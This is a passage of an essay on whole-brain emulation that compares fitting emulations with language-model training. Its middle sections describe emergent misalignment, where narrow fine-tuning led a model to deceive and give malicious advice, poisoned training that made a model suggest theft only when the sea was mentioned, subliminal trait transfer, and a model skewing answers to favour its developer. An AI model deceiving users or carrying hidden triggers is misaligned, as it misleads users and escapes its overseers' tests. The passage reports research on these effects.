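Near-perfect agreement on familiar moral questions and much weaker agreement on altered ones is close to what the worry about language models predicts. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on ten million human choices, did about as well as plain Llama on the reworded descriptions, so that training had not solved the problem either. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might do much better. Some of the rewordings were also very strange, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", so people's own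 ratings of them varied widely.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a different weakness in Centaur. In the usual test, Centaur predicts a person's next choice from that person's real choices so far. They also had Centaur play by itself, adding each of its choices to the record it used for the next.

The difference matters because a crude rule can predict well without behaving well. Suppose a person plays two slot machines 100 times. The first machine is better for the first 50 turns, and the second is better after that. The person switches once, a few turns after the change. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 of the 99 choices after the first right, but it never switches when it plays by itself.

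Centaur did something similar in a game of this kind. It predicted choices better than Llama did, though the choices in this test came from a standard learning model instead of people. When it played by itself, it adapted less than Llama after the change, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that no longer paid. It also made many more errors than people do in a card-sorting test that was not in its training data.

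The two teams disagree about one experiment, in which players decide how much to explore before settling on a machine. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, playing by itself, averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's proportion of good choices did not rise over a game as people's did. Both could be right, because the teams looked at different features of the behaviour, and a model can match people's average score without playing as they do.

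An emulation would always have to run by itself. If its builders fitted it by giving it the original's real history before each choice, it might score well but still drift once its own mistakes became part of its history. Their tests would need to include long unassisted runs, in which the emulation would soon face situations the original never met.

### Shortcuts and missing limits

Centaur may succeed by using statistical patterns in the lists of choices while making little use of information about the experiment. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to choose the letter J every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models in all four tasks. When they removed everything except the choices, it still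 did better in two.

The false instruction is a slightly unfair test. The record showed that the person was plainly not choosing J every time, so ignoring the instruction was the right way to predict their choices. Centaur also did best with the proper instructions, so it must have made some use of them.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) gives stronger evidence against a pure shortcut. Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data, then hid what the participants had seen and the results they had got, leaving only their choices visible. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, which shows that the models were using the content of the experiments.

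In the same study, a good fit to familiar experiments was a poor guide to performance on new ones. On experiments from the training data, eight comparable models had losses within 0.028 of one another, and even small models could match Centaur. On 18 new experiments, the same eight were up to 0.244 apart. All 14 trained models beat the best untrained one on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones.

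Centaur also lacks some of the limits that shape human thought. According to a report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Centaur's training data included tests of memory for digits, so it had learned to predict people's performance without acquiring the limit behind it. Bowers also got it to give a reaction time of one millisecond, but this result means less because a language model has no reaction time of its own and only produces the figure as text.

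*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that such behaviour arises because Centaur lacks basic human constraints, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur provides no account of the mechanisms of cognition. Centaur can still be useful despite these objections. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, ran each on 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and built theories from the results. Some of these theories also held for real people.

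An emulation should reproduce these limits better than a language model does. A person forgets the eighth digit because of how their memory circuits work, and an emulation that copied those circuits accurately would forget it too, even if the fitting data included no test of digit memory. If an emulation remembered 256 digits, its builders would know at once that something was wrong. A missing limit on ambition or anger would be harder to notice, because there is no standard test of either on which everyone scores about the same.

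### Small changes that spread

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, meaning they train it further on a small, specialised set of examples. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning makes the model behave badly in ways that have little to do with those examples. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, describes training a model to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious advice on other subjects, deceived people, and in one case praised the Nazis.

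The examples do not have to look harmful. Evans and his colleagues trained another model on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes, such as their favourite soup and composer. The facts all matched Adolf Hitler, but none named him. The model began to call itself Hitler and to express his political views, which the researchers had left out of the training data.

Evans thinks that fine-tuning often changes the character a model plays. Human writing contains many characters who are malicious in general but hardly any who sabotage Python code and are otherwise kind, so training more easily produces a generally malicious one. He does not consider this a full explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the cause is still contested, and that the measured size of the effect can change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. Some measurements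 also fail to separate malice from a general loss of ability.

The effect itself is well established. It appears across different families and sizes of model, and even when developers train only a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter changes a table of connection strengths W by

ΔW = b · aᵀ

where a and b are lists of numbers and each entry in ΔW is one number from b multiplied by one from a. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, training can set only 2,000 numbers instead of a million. So a small number of fitted parameters is no guarantee that fitting will have a small or local effect.

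Evans's explanation probably doesn't apply directly to an emulation, because it would not have learned many possible characters for itself by training on text. But brains also have parameters that affect many kinds of behaviour at once. If modellers adjusted the strength of a dopamine signal until an emulation gambled as its original had, the change might also affect how impulsively it spoke to friends or how readily it broke a promise. This is an inference from how neuromodulation works, and nobody has tested it in an emulation.

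The starting point also influences how a change spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on a set of test questions before the narrow training, and from this they could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If the same is true of brains, an emulation's human wiring might influence how changes to it spread. A badly fitted emulation might then be both irritable and impulsive, as some people are, which would at least be easier to recognise than an unfamiliar pattern of faults.

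Evans's team also tried to dilute bad examples with good ones. They trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with a few seafood recipes that contained something poisonous. The model gave sensible advice on how to make money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. An ordinary safety test would probably have missed this, because few testers would think to mention the sea.

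An emulation with few fitted parameters might be safer than a language model, which has enough free parameters to behave well in general but badly on one subject. If an emulation's builders could change only a few dozen numbers that act throughout the brain, a fault would be hard to confine to one subject, so ordinary tests would be more likely to reveal it. An emulation with billions of separately fitted synapses would not have this advantage.

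### Traits that pass between related models

Subliminal learning is a more hopeful comparison. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a language model with some trait, such as a love of owls, wrote sequences of numbers that had nothing to do with the trait. The researchers removed anything that might refer to owls and trained a second model on the numbers, and it also came to prefer owls. According to Evans, the effect was strongest when both models were derived from the same base model.

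A system with two adjustable numbers, p and q, shows how this could happen. Its output on a number task is p + q, and its liking for owls is q. In both teacher and student, p and q start at 0. The teacher then acquires a liking for owls, which raises its q to 1 and therefore its output on the number task to 1. The student trains only to match that output. Since p and q affect the output equally, gradient descent raises both to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's liking for owls, though nothing in its training concerned owls. If the student had been built differently, with a third number r setting its liking for owls, r would have stayed at 0.

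The same reasoning works for larger systems when the differences are small. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let J describe how much each parameter affects each training output. With a squared loss, a small step of gradient descent changes the student's parameters by an amount proportional to JᵀJΔ. How far this step goes in the teacher's direction depends on

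Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which is a square and so can't be negative. A small enough step therefore does not take the student further from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about.

This might help an emulation that starts from a person's real wiring, with the original person as the teacher. If the equations were right and the starting values close to the true ones, fitting the emulation to dull records such as reaction times could also bring it closer to the original in traits that nobody had recorded. A language model trained on the same records would not have this advantage, because its parameters don't correspond to anything in the person's brain.

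This inference from language models and a toy example could be weakened by several things. The student in the example acquired only half the trait, and its p moved away from the teacher's value of 0. Two related language models start with all their parameters in common, whereas an emulation and its original would share only the measured ones. If the scan had missed a synapse, their structures would also differ, and the fit could make a correct parameter wrong.

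The effect may also be less general than it seemed. Researchers have found it in several models, including GPT-4o and versions of Qwen and Gemma, but *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation, a training method that Centaur's builders also used. Evans says similar effects occur in tiny neural networks, which suggests that shared starting points matter more widely. Until researchers settle this, the comparison gives emulation builders little more than a reason to run the experiment on small artificial brains.

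Subliminal learning could also affect emulations. Suppose a company built many emulations from one generic brain and used conversations with an early one to fit the later ones. A fault in the early emulation might pass to the others, even if the company had removed every conversation that showed it.

### Where the two cases differ

The most important difference from a language model is still that an emulation starts with measured wiring, which may hold much of one person's memory and character before any training. If the measurements are good, fitting only has to fill in what they left out.

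An emulation might also have far fewer free parameters, though this depends on which values its builders can share between cells. Centaur's adapters contain about 100 million parameters. An emulation with 5,000 cell types and 100 shared values for each type would have 500,000. If each synapse had its own fitted value, the emulation would have more parameters than any language model.

Another difference is that a person has drives that did not come from imitation. People get hungry, tired, fond of one another and ashamed, and these feelings influence their choices even when they have no example to follow. A language model has learned how people write about such feelings but has no body or brainstem. An emulation might keep the person's drives, but the circuits behind them rely heavily on chemistry that a scan leaves out, so the emulation may not reproduce them accurately.

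Sceptics of emulation argue that language models have an advantage of their own, because developers can see inside them more easily and have put far more work into aligning and testing them. The claim about testing is hard to dispute, since hundreds of millions of people use language models and nobody has built a human emulation. Testing an emulation would also be expensive. By one estimate, the computers needed to run one emulation could run more than a thousand copies of a leading language model. Some tests might also distress the emulated person, who could suffer.

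The claim about seeing inside is less clear. Evans describes two methods for language models. In the first, researchers compare a model's internal activity with and without a trait, such as flattery, and use the difference to monitor the trait or turn it down. In the second, they train a language model to describe another model's internal activity in plain words. This second method has uncovered hidden information, but it also produces false explanations, and Evans doubts that it can find a harmful behaviour that is not active at the time.

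Researchers could try both methods on an emulation, because software can record every simulated neuron. They could also draw on more than a century of neuroscience to interpret the recordings and on their experience with people to interpret the behaviour. But they could not yet say what the activity of most individual neurons means, and the plain-word method would need examples for which someone already knew the right description.

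Asking the same question twice with one detail changed is a test that works on language models and would suit emulations especially well. Evans's team asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, how likely the boom in AI investment was to end in a crash. It gave lower estimates if the user had mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user had mentioned Google or OpenAI. The comparison is fair because the model does not remember one version of the question when it answers the other. A human would remember, but testers could return an emulation to the same saved state before each question. They could then measure exactly how much a bribe or a threat changed its answer, though they would have no equally exact measurement of the original person to compare it with.

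## Ways to rely less on behavioural fitting

Builders can rely less on behavioural fitting by measuring more of the brain, fitting to data that reveal more than behaviour does, or checking how much their results depend on the fit. Researchers have tried most of these methods only in animals or simulations, and each is difficult to apply to a human brain.

Some modellers are moving towards more behavioural fitting. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026) proposes large models with wiring based on the brain's anatomy. Modellers would start the parameters at biologically plausible values, then use gradient descent to improve performance on perceptual, cognitive and motor tasks. This suits research into how a brain's structure supports its abilities, but the gap-filling argument is a reason not to use it to copy a person.

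### Predicting parameters from molecules

In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) propose a program that would turn an image of brain tissue into the parameters a simulator needs. They call it a compiler, after the software that translates code into machine instructions. The image would have to show the wiring and also molecules such as receptors. For each parameter, the compiler would return a range of likely values.

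A machine-learning model could learn which molecular patterns go with which cell responses. To train it, experimenters would disturb a piece of living tissue with light, drugs or electric current, record how its cells respond, then label and image the same piece. Nobody has collected such a dataset, which Kording and colleagues think would need paired measurements from hundreds of classes of synapse, with several disturbances for each.

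The scale of electrical recording doubles only about every seven years, but the plan would not require recording a whole brain, because the compiler would learn from synapses and pieces of neurons. Modellers could then apply the compiler to any brain imaged in the same way.

Experimenters can check this training cell by cell, as they can with the structural approach that Zanichelli and colleagues favour. Kording and colleagues contrast this training with the fly visual model, whose parameters might need refitting if the task changed.

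Even a rough prediction could rule out many parameter values that fit the behaviour. In the two-parameter neuron, the responses to steady inputs fixed only the ratio of synaptic strength w to membrane leak g, at 2. Suppose the compiler predicts that w is between 1.8 and 2.2. Then g must be between 0.9 and 1.1, and the fit can no longer end at w = 20 and g = 10. The neuron's gain at 100 Hz must be between 0.28 and 0.35, whereas without the prediction it could have been almost anything from 0 to 2.

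Kording and colleagues want the field to agree on tests before anyone announces results. The tests would cover synapses, whole cells and circuits, and would use disturbances left out of the training data. They suggest starting with the retina, where the input is light, the output is spikes, and biologists know the cell types well. They write that if the method fails even there, the programme fails.

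The paired data would be hard to get in humans because living human brain tissue comes mostly from surgery. A compiler trained on mice instead might make systematic errors on people, and Kording and colleagues count such differences between species among the main technical challenges. Images of dead tissue also can't show the state of a person's neuromodulators at a given moment, so the compiler would have to give different ranges for different states. A slice of tissue survives in a dish for hours or days, which is too short to reveal a learning rule that acts over months, so the plasticity rules could be among the last parameters that builders still had to fit.

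The amount of data is also an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain at synaptic resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or more than two billion one-terabyte drives.

### Recording some of the neurons

Recordings from a few neurons may be enough to work out the activity of the others if the connectome is known. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this with pairs of simulated networks. In each pair, a teacher network stood in for a real brain, and a student network had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input.

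Beiran's *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* shows that a student network with its teacher's wiring can perform the teacher's task well, yet its neurons often behave differently from the teacher's. A student trained instead to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons also predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance. The teachers included networks based on two fly connectomes, one of a larva's circuit for movement and one of the adult's internal compass.

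The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning how many independent patterns it combines. It did not depend on the number of neurons. A simplified case shows why. Suppose two signals, a and b, circulate through a network, and the wiring determines how much of each signal reaches each neuron:

- neuron A receives a + b
- neuron B receives a − b
- neuron C receives 2a + b

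If recordings show that A is receiving 5 and B is receiving 1, then a = 3 and b = 2, so C must be receiving 8. We could calculate the input to every other neuron from the same two recordings, whether the network had 300 neurons or 300,000. With D signals, recording D well-chosen neurons would be enough.

Without the connectome, nobody would know that C receives 2a + b, so the recordings from A and B would not help. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that in their networks, too, a student without the wiring failed to predict the unrecorded neurons.

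The choice of neurons matters too. Recording a neuron that receives 2a + 2b would add nothing to a recording of A. Experimenters could use the researchers' theory to estimate which neurons would be most informative and record those first.

Matching the activity still leaves some parameters undetermined. In the example, C's firing threshold remains unknown, and errors in several neurons' thresholds can cancel out and still give the correct a and b. Those errors might stop cancelling in a new situation that adds a third signal.

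No one knows how many independent patterns a human brain's activity combines. The fly's compass mainly has to represent one angle, whereas a human brain has to support speech, memory, planning and emotions such as anger. If recording a few hundred neurons were enough, the electrodes that surgeons already implant in patients could come close to recording that many, although surgeons place them according to the patient's medical needs rather than the theory's requirements. If millions of neurons had to be recorded, no existing method would work. The person would also have to volunteer to be recorded while alive, even though the recordings would become useful only after their death.

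### A richer target is still a target

The parameters of a model fitted to neural activity may still not be identifiable, but neural activity carries much more information than behaviour. At 10 bits a second, behaviour provides 9,000 bits in 15 minutes. In the same time, a hundred neurons that each fire five times a second would provide 450,000 bits if every spike carried one bit.

*Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) shows how well such a fit can work when measurements constrain it. The model of a mouse's primary visual cortex has about 67,000 neurons and draws on electron microscope images, recordings from single cells and from connected cells, and large-scale electrode recordings. The team trained it only on brief responses to drifting stripes, but it generalised to new contrasts and to natural scenes.

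Training also sorted the model's inhibitory connections into distinct groups that had outsized control over the network's activity. So even in one of the most thoroughly measured models, fitting determined some of the most influential structure. Builders emulating a person would want to confirm that such groups exist in the person's brain tissue.

### Disturbing the circuit

Perturbing neurons can distinguish between models that ordinary recordings cannot. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues tested this in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that experimenters can switch them on or off.

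They began with two simulated circuits, each with two areas of 250 neurons, A and B. Signals passed only from A to B in one circuit, while B also sent signals back in the other. In both, the areas responded to a stimulus about half the time and always together, so recordings from the two circuits looked almost the same. Silencing B distinguishes the circuits, because it can affect A only if B sends signals there.

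The team fitted two kinds of network to the ordinary recordings, which included no perturbations. The generic kind could use any connections that improved the fit. The constrained kind had spiking neurons and followed some rules from biology. Each neuron could only excite or only inhibit its targets (Dale's law), and inhibitory neurons could connect only within their own area. The fitting also favoured sparse connections between areas.

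The researchers then repeated the comparison with recordings from mice that had learned to lick a spout after a touch on the whisker. These models had 1,500 neurons across six areas of the cortex. In the table, lower numbers are better.

| Test | Generic network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| One-way circuit, ordinary activity | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| One-way circuit, perturbed activity | 1.15 | 0.25 |
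| Two-way circuit, ordinary activity | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Two-way circuit, perturbed activity | 1.22 | 0.28 |
| Simulated circuits, error in predicted change of response rate | 48.5 points | 7 points |
| Mice, ordinary activity | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Mice, error in predicted change of licking rate | 21 points | 16 points |

Every time, the generic network matched ordinary activity better but predicted the perturbations worse. When the team silenced B, the generic network's area A responded on every trial. In the original circuits, silencing B changed A's response rate by at most 3 percentage points. A modeller choosing between the two networks by their fit to ordinary recordings would have chosen the wrong one.

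The advantage in mice was real but much smaller, and the constrained model underestimated the effect of silencing three of the six areas.

Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement, while spiking neurons and sparse connections made no clear difference. Sourmpis and colleagues suggest that this is because the experimenters silenced each area by activating its inhibitory neurons with light. A model in which those neurons have the wrong connections will respond wrongly to the light. Different constraints might matter for other disturbances; accurate receptors, for instance, would probably matter more for predicting a drug's effect.

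A human emulation would start with two helpful constraints. A connectome shows where inhibitory neurons connect, and predictions of each neuron's transmitter usually show whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The parameters still to be fitted are mostly chemical, so the builders would need experiments that disturb the brain's chemistry.

Optogenetics requires genetic engineering, so builders would have to use cruder ways of disturbing the brain in people. Magnetic pulses from outside the skull can briefly disrupt a patch of cortex, surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain directly, and many drugs have well-studied targets. Scientists could record how each disturbance affected a volunteer's speech, memory and mood.

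### Keeping every setting that fits

Even with all these data, more than one setting of the parameters will probably fit, so builders would still need to compare many settings, as Gutenkunst and colleagues do, and treat any disagreement among them as a warning.

Researchers should look at the worst result across parameter draws as well as the average. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) studied a 4,604-neuron model of the circuits that fruit flies use to walk. Other researchers had found that 148 of the neurons were enough to produce the walking rhythm. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this reduced circuit with 32 new random draws of the model's parameters. The rhythm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.017, within their tolerance of 0.05, but it fell by 0.332 in the worst draw. Adding one more neuron cut the worst drop to 0.004.

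They define a stricter standard, robust sufficiency, under which a reduced circuit must do its job with every parameter setting in a plausible range. The same idea applied to an emulation would require that

max over u in U of D(u) ≤ ε

where

- U is the set of parameter settings that the data allow;
- D(u) is how far the emulation departs from acceptable behaviour when it runs with setting u;
- ε is the largest departure that its builders will tolerate.

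Mahdavi and colleagues did not calculate this maximum for the fly model, and random draws can easily miss it. Even if all 32 draws pass a test, the true failure rate could be as high as about 9%. If one in 100 of the settings that fit would make an emulation break its promises, builders would have to run about 300 random settings to have a 95% chance of finding one. If only one in 10,000 would, they would have to run about 30,000.

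Few projects could afford to run 30,000 human emulations. Each might also be a person, so the test could mean creating thousands of people and shutting most of them down. If builders knew which circuits a decision depends on, they could reduce the cost by running only those.

Builders can also use disagreement between versions of the emulation to choose what to measure next. If the versions that break promises all have an unusually high value for one receptor, the builders can go back to the preserved tissue and measure that receptor. Until then, they could let the emulation act only on decisions that every version would make.

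### Practising on synthetic brains

The 2023 uploading dialogue included a proposal to test reconstruction methods on an artificial circuit that the testers fully understand. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* describes a public contest of this kind. Software grows virtual neurons, connects them into a working circuit, and generates the images a microscope would take of it. Contestants try to reconstruct the circuit from the data. The organisers know everything about the original, so they can score the reconstruction's structure, activity and behaviour separately.

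The contest starts with simple circuits and gets harder in stages. It is modelled on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that helped researchers compare and improve computer vision systems. In December 2025, Carboncopies (2025) was still preparing to launch the contest.

Scoring behaviour and parameter recovery separately would reveal methods that get the behaviour right with the wrong parameters. Suppose one method matches 98% of a synthetic circuit's behaviour but recovers only 40% of its parameters, while another matches 95% and recovers 90%. With a real brain, builders would see only the behavioural scores and might choose the first method.

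Organisers could also test methods by including a slow chemical signal in the synthetic brain but omitting it from the equations they give contestants. A trustworthy method would report that no parameter setting fits well, rather than adjust other parameters until the mismatch disappeared.

A method that fails on clean synthetic data will almost certainly fail on real tissue. Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence of how the method will do on a human brain, partly because the early circuits will be tiny by comparison. A search that can recover a thousand parameters may have no chance of recovering a billion.

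### Understanding the brain first

Some AI safety researchers doubt that assembling accurate models of brain cells will produce a working emulation. They would rather work out what each part of the brain does, and how, before trying to reproduce it.

One of their examples is oxytocin, a hormone that neurons in a mother's hypothalamus release in pulses every few minutes while she breastfeeds. Neuroscientists knew exactly what a model of these neurons had to do, but they spent decades studying the cells before they could reproduce the pulses from the cells' properties. An engineer who knows what the pulses are for could program them directly into an emulation, replacing many uncertain cell parameters with a few whose purpose is clear.

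Understanding what neurons are for also helps builders decide which missing details matter. For example, animals learn to avoid a food that makes them ill several hours later. A scientist who characterised the neurons involved by tracking only the last few seconds of their activity would miss the process that links the food to the illness. Knowing what the neurons were for would tell the scientist to look for that process.

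This route would not remove the need for personal data. Even if someone discovered how brains in general produce anger and let it fade, an emulation's builders would still need to know how quickly it faded in the person being emulated. They might well fit that number to behaviour, but they would at least have some idea of what else it affected, unlike with an arbitrary synapse.

Understanding how an emulation works also makes it easier to build modified minds. Without that understanding, most changes to an emulation will probably break it. Engineers who understood its learning and its drives could enlarge the cortex, or replace its concern for other people with a desire to raise a company's share price. If the research were public, people with no interest in copying anyone could use it too.

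An emulation that nobody understands would offer only partial protection against this. A team that can fit an emulation to its original's behaviour already has the software to fit it to something else, such as sales, and can use gradient descent without understanding the result. Careful measurement may reduce this risk as well, because it would leave such a team fewer fitted parameters to adjust.

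### What builders would need to disclose

Outsiders can't judge whether an emulation is a copy from a demonstration or a single accuracy score. They would need to know which parameters the builders fitted and to what data. Part of an invented disclosure might look like this:

| Part of the emulation | Source of its values | Data used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Brain scan | None |
| Synaptic strengths | Predicted from synapse size and receptors | None |
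| Resting voltages | Fitted within a measured range | Brain scans of the living person |
| Response to dopamine | Fitted | Gambling tasks |
| Learning rules | Fitted | Ten years of letters |
| Speech decoder | Trained | 2,000 hours of recorded speech |

A reviewer could see from this disclosure that the emulation's response to dopamine is based entirely on how the person gambled, and might then ask for a test of impulsiveness in another setting. The disclosure should also give the range of values that the measurements allowed for each parameter before fitting, because a parameter that could have moved by 5% matters less than one that could have moved a hundredfold.

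Builders should report how many versions they rejected. Suppose a badly wrong emulation has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If a team builds 20 such versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Someone who hears only about the version that passed would think the test was much stricter than it was.

Mahdavi and colleagues set a good example by reporting all seven runs of one of their searches for the smallest walking circuit. Each run started from a different random point. Five runs reached 148 neurons, and three of those found the published circuit. The other two stopped at 319 and 4,046 neurons. The paper explains that reporting only the best run would have made the method look more reliable than it is.

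The reasons for rejecting versions of an emulation matter as much as the number rejected. A team that discarded 50 versions because they crashed has learned something about its software. But if it discarded them because they sounded resentful, it selected for versions that don't sound resentful, so a calm interview with the one it kept is weak evidence that the emulation is calm.

Another useful figure is the system's performance without the emulated brain. In one of Mahdavi and colleagues' models of a fly's nerve cord, the input and output neurons alone reproduced about 95% of the response, so almost any claim about the neurons in between would have looked correct. Builders of a human emulation could disconnect the brain from the speech decoder and publish what the decoder produced by itself.

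*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests funding a reporting checklist for neuroscience papers, for journals to adopt. Fitted parameters would be a sensible item on it. Full details of a human emulation would expose the person's private life and could help others alter the emulation, so builders might have to give them to auditors instead of publishing them. The auditors could also withhold some of the person's recordings from the builders from the start, so that the builders could not fit the emulation to them, even by accident.
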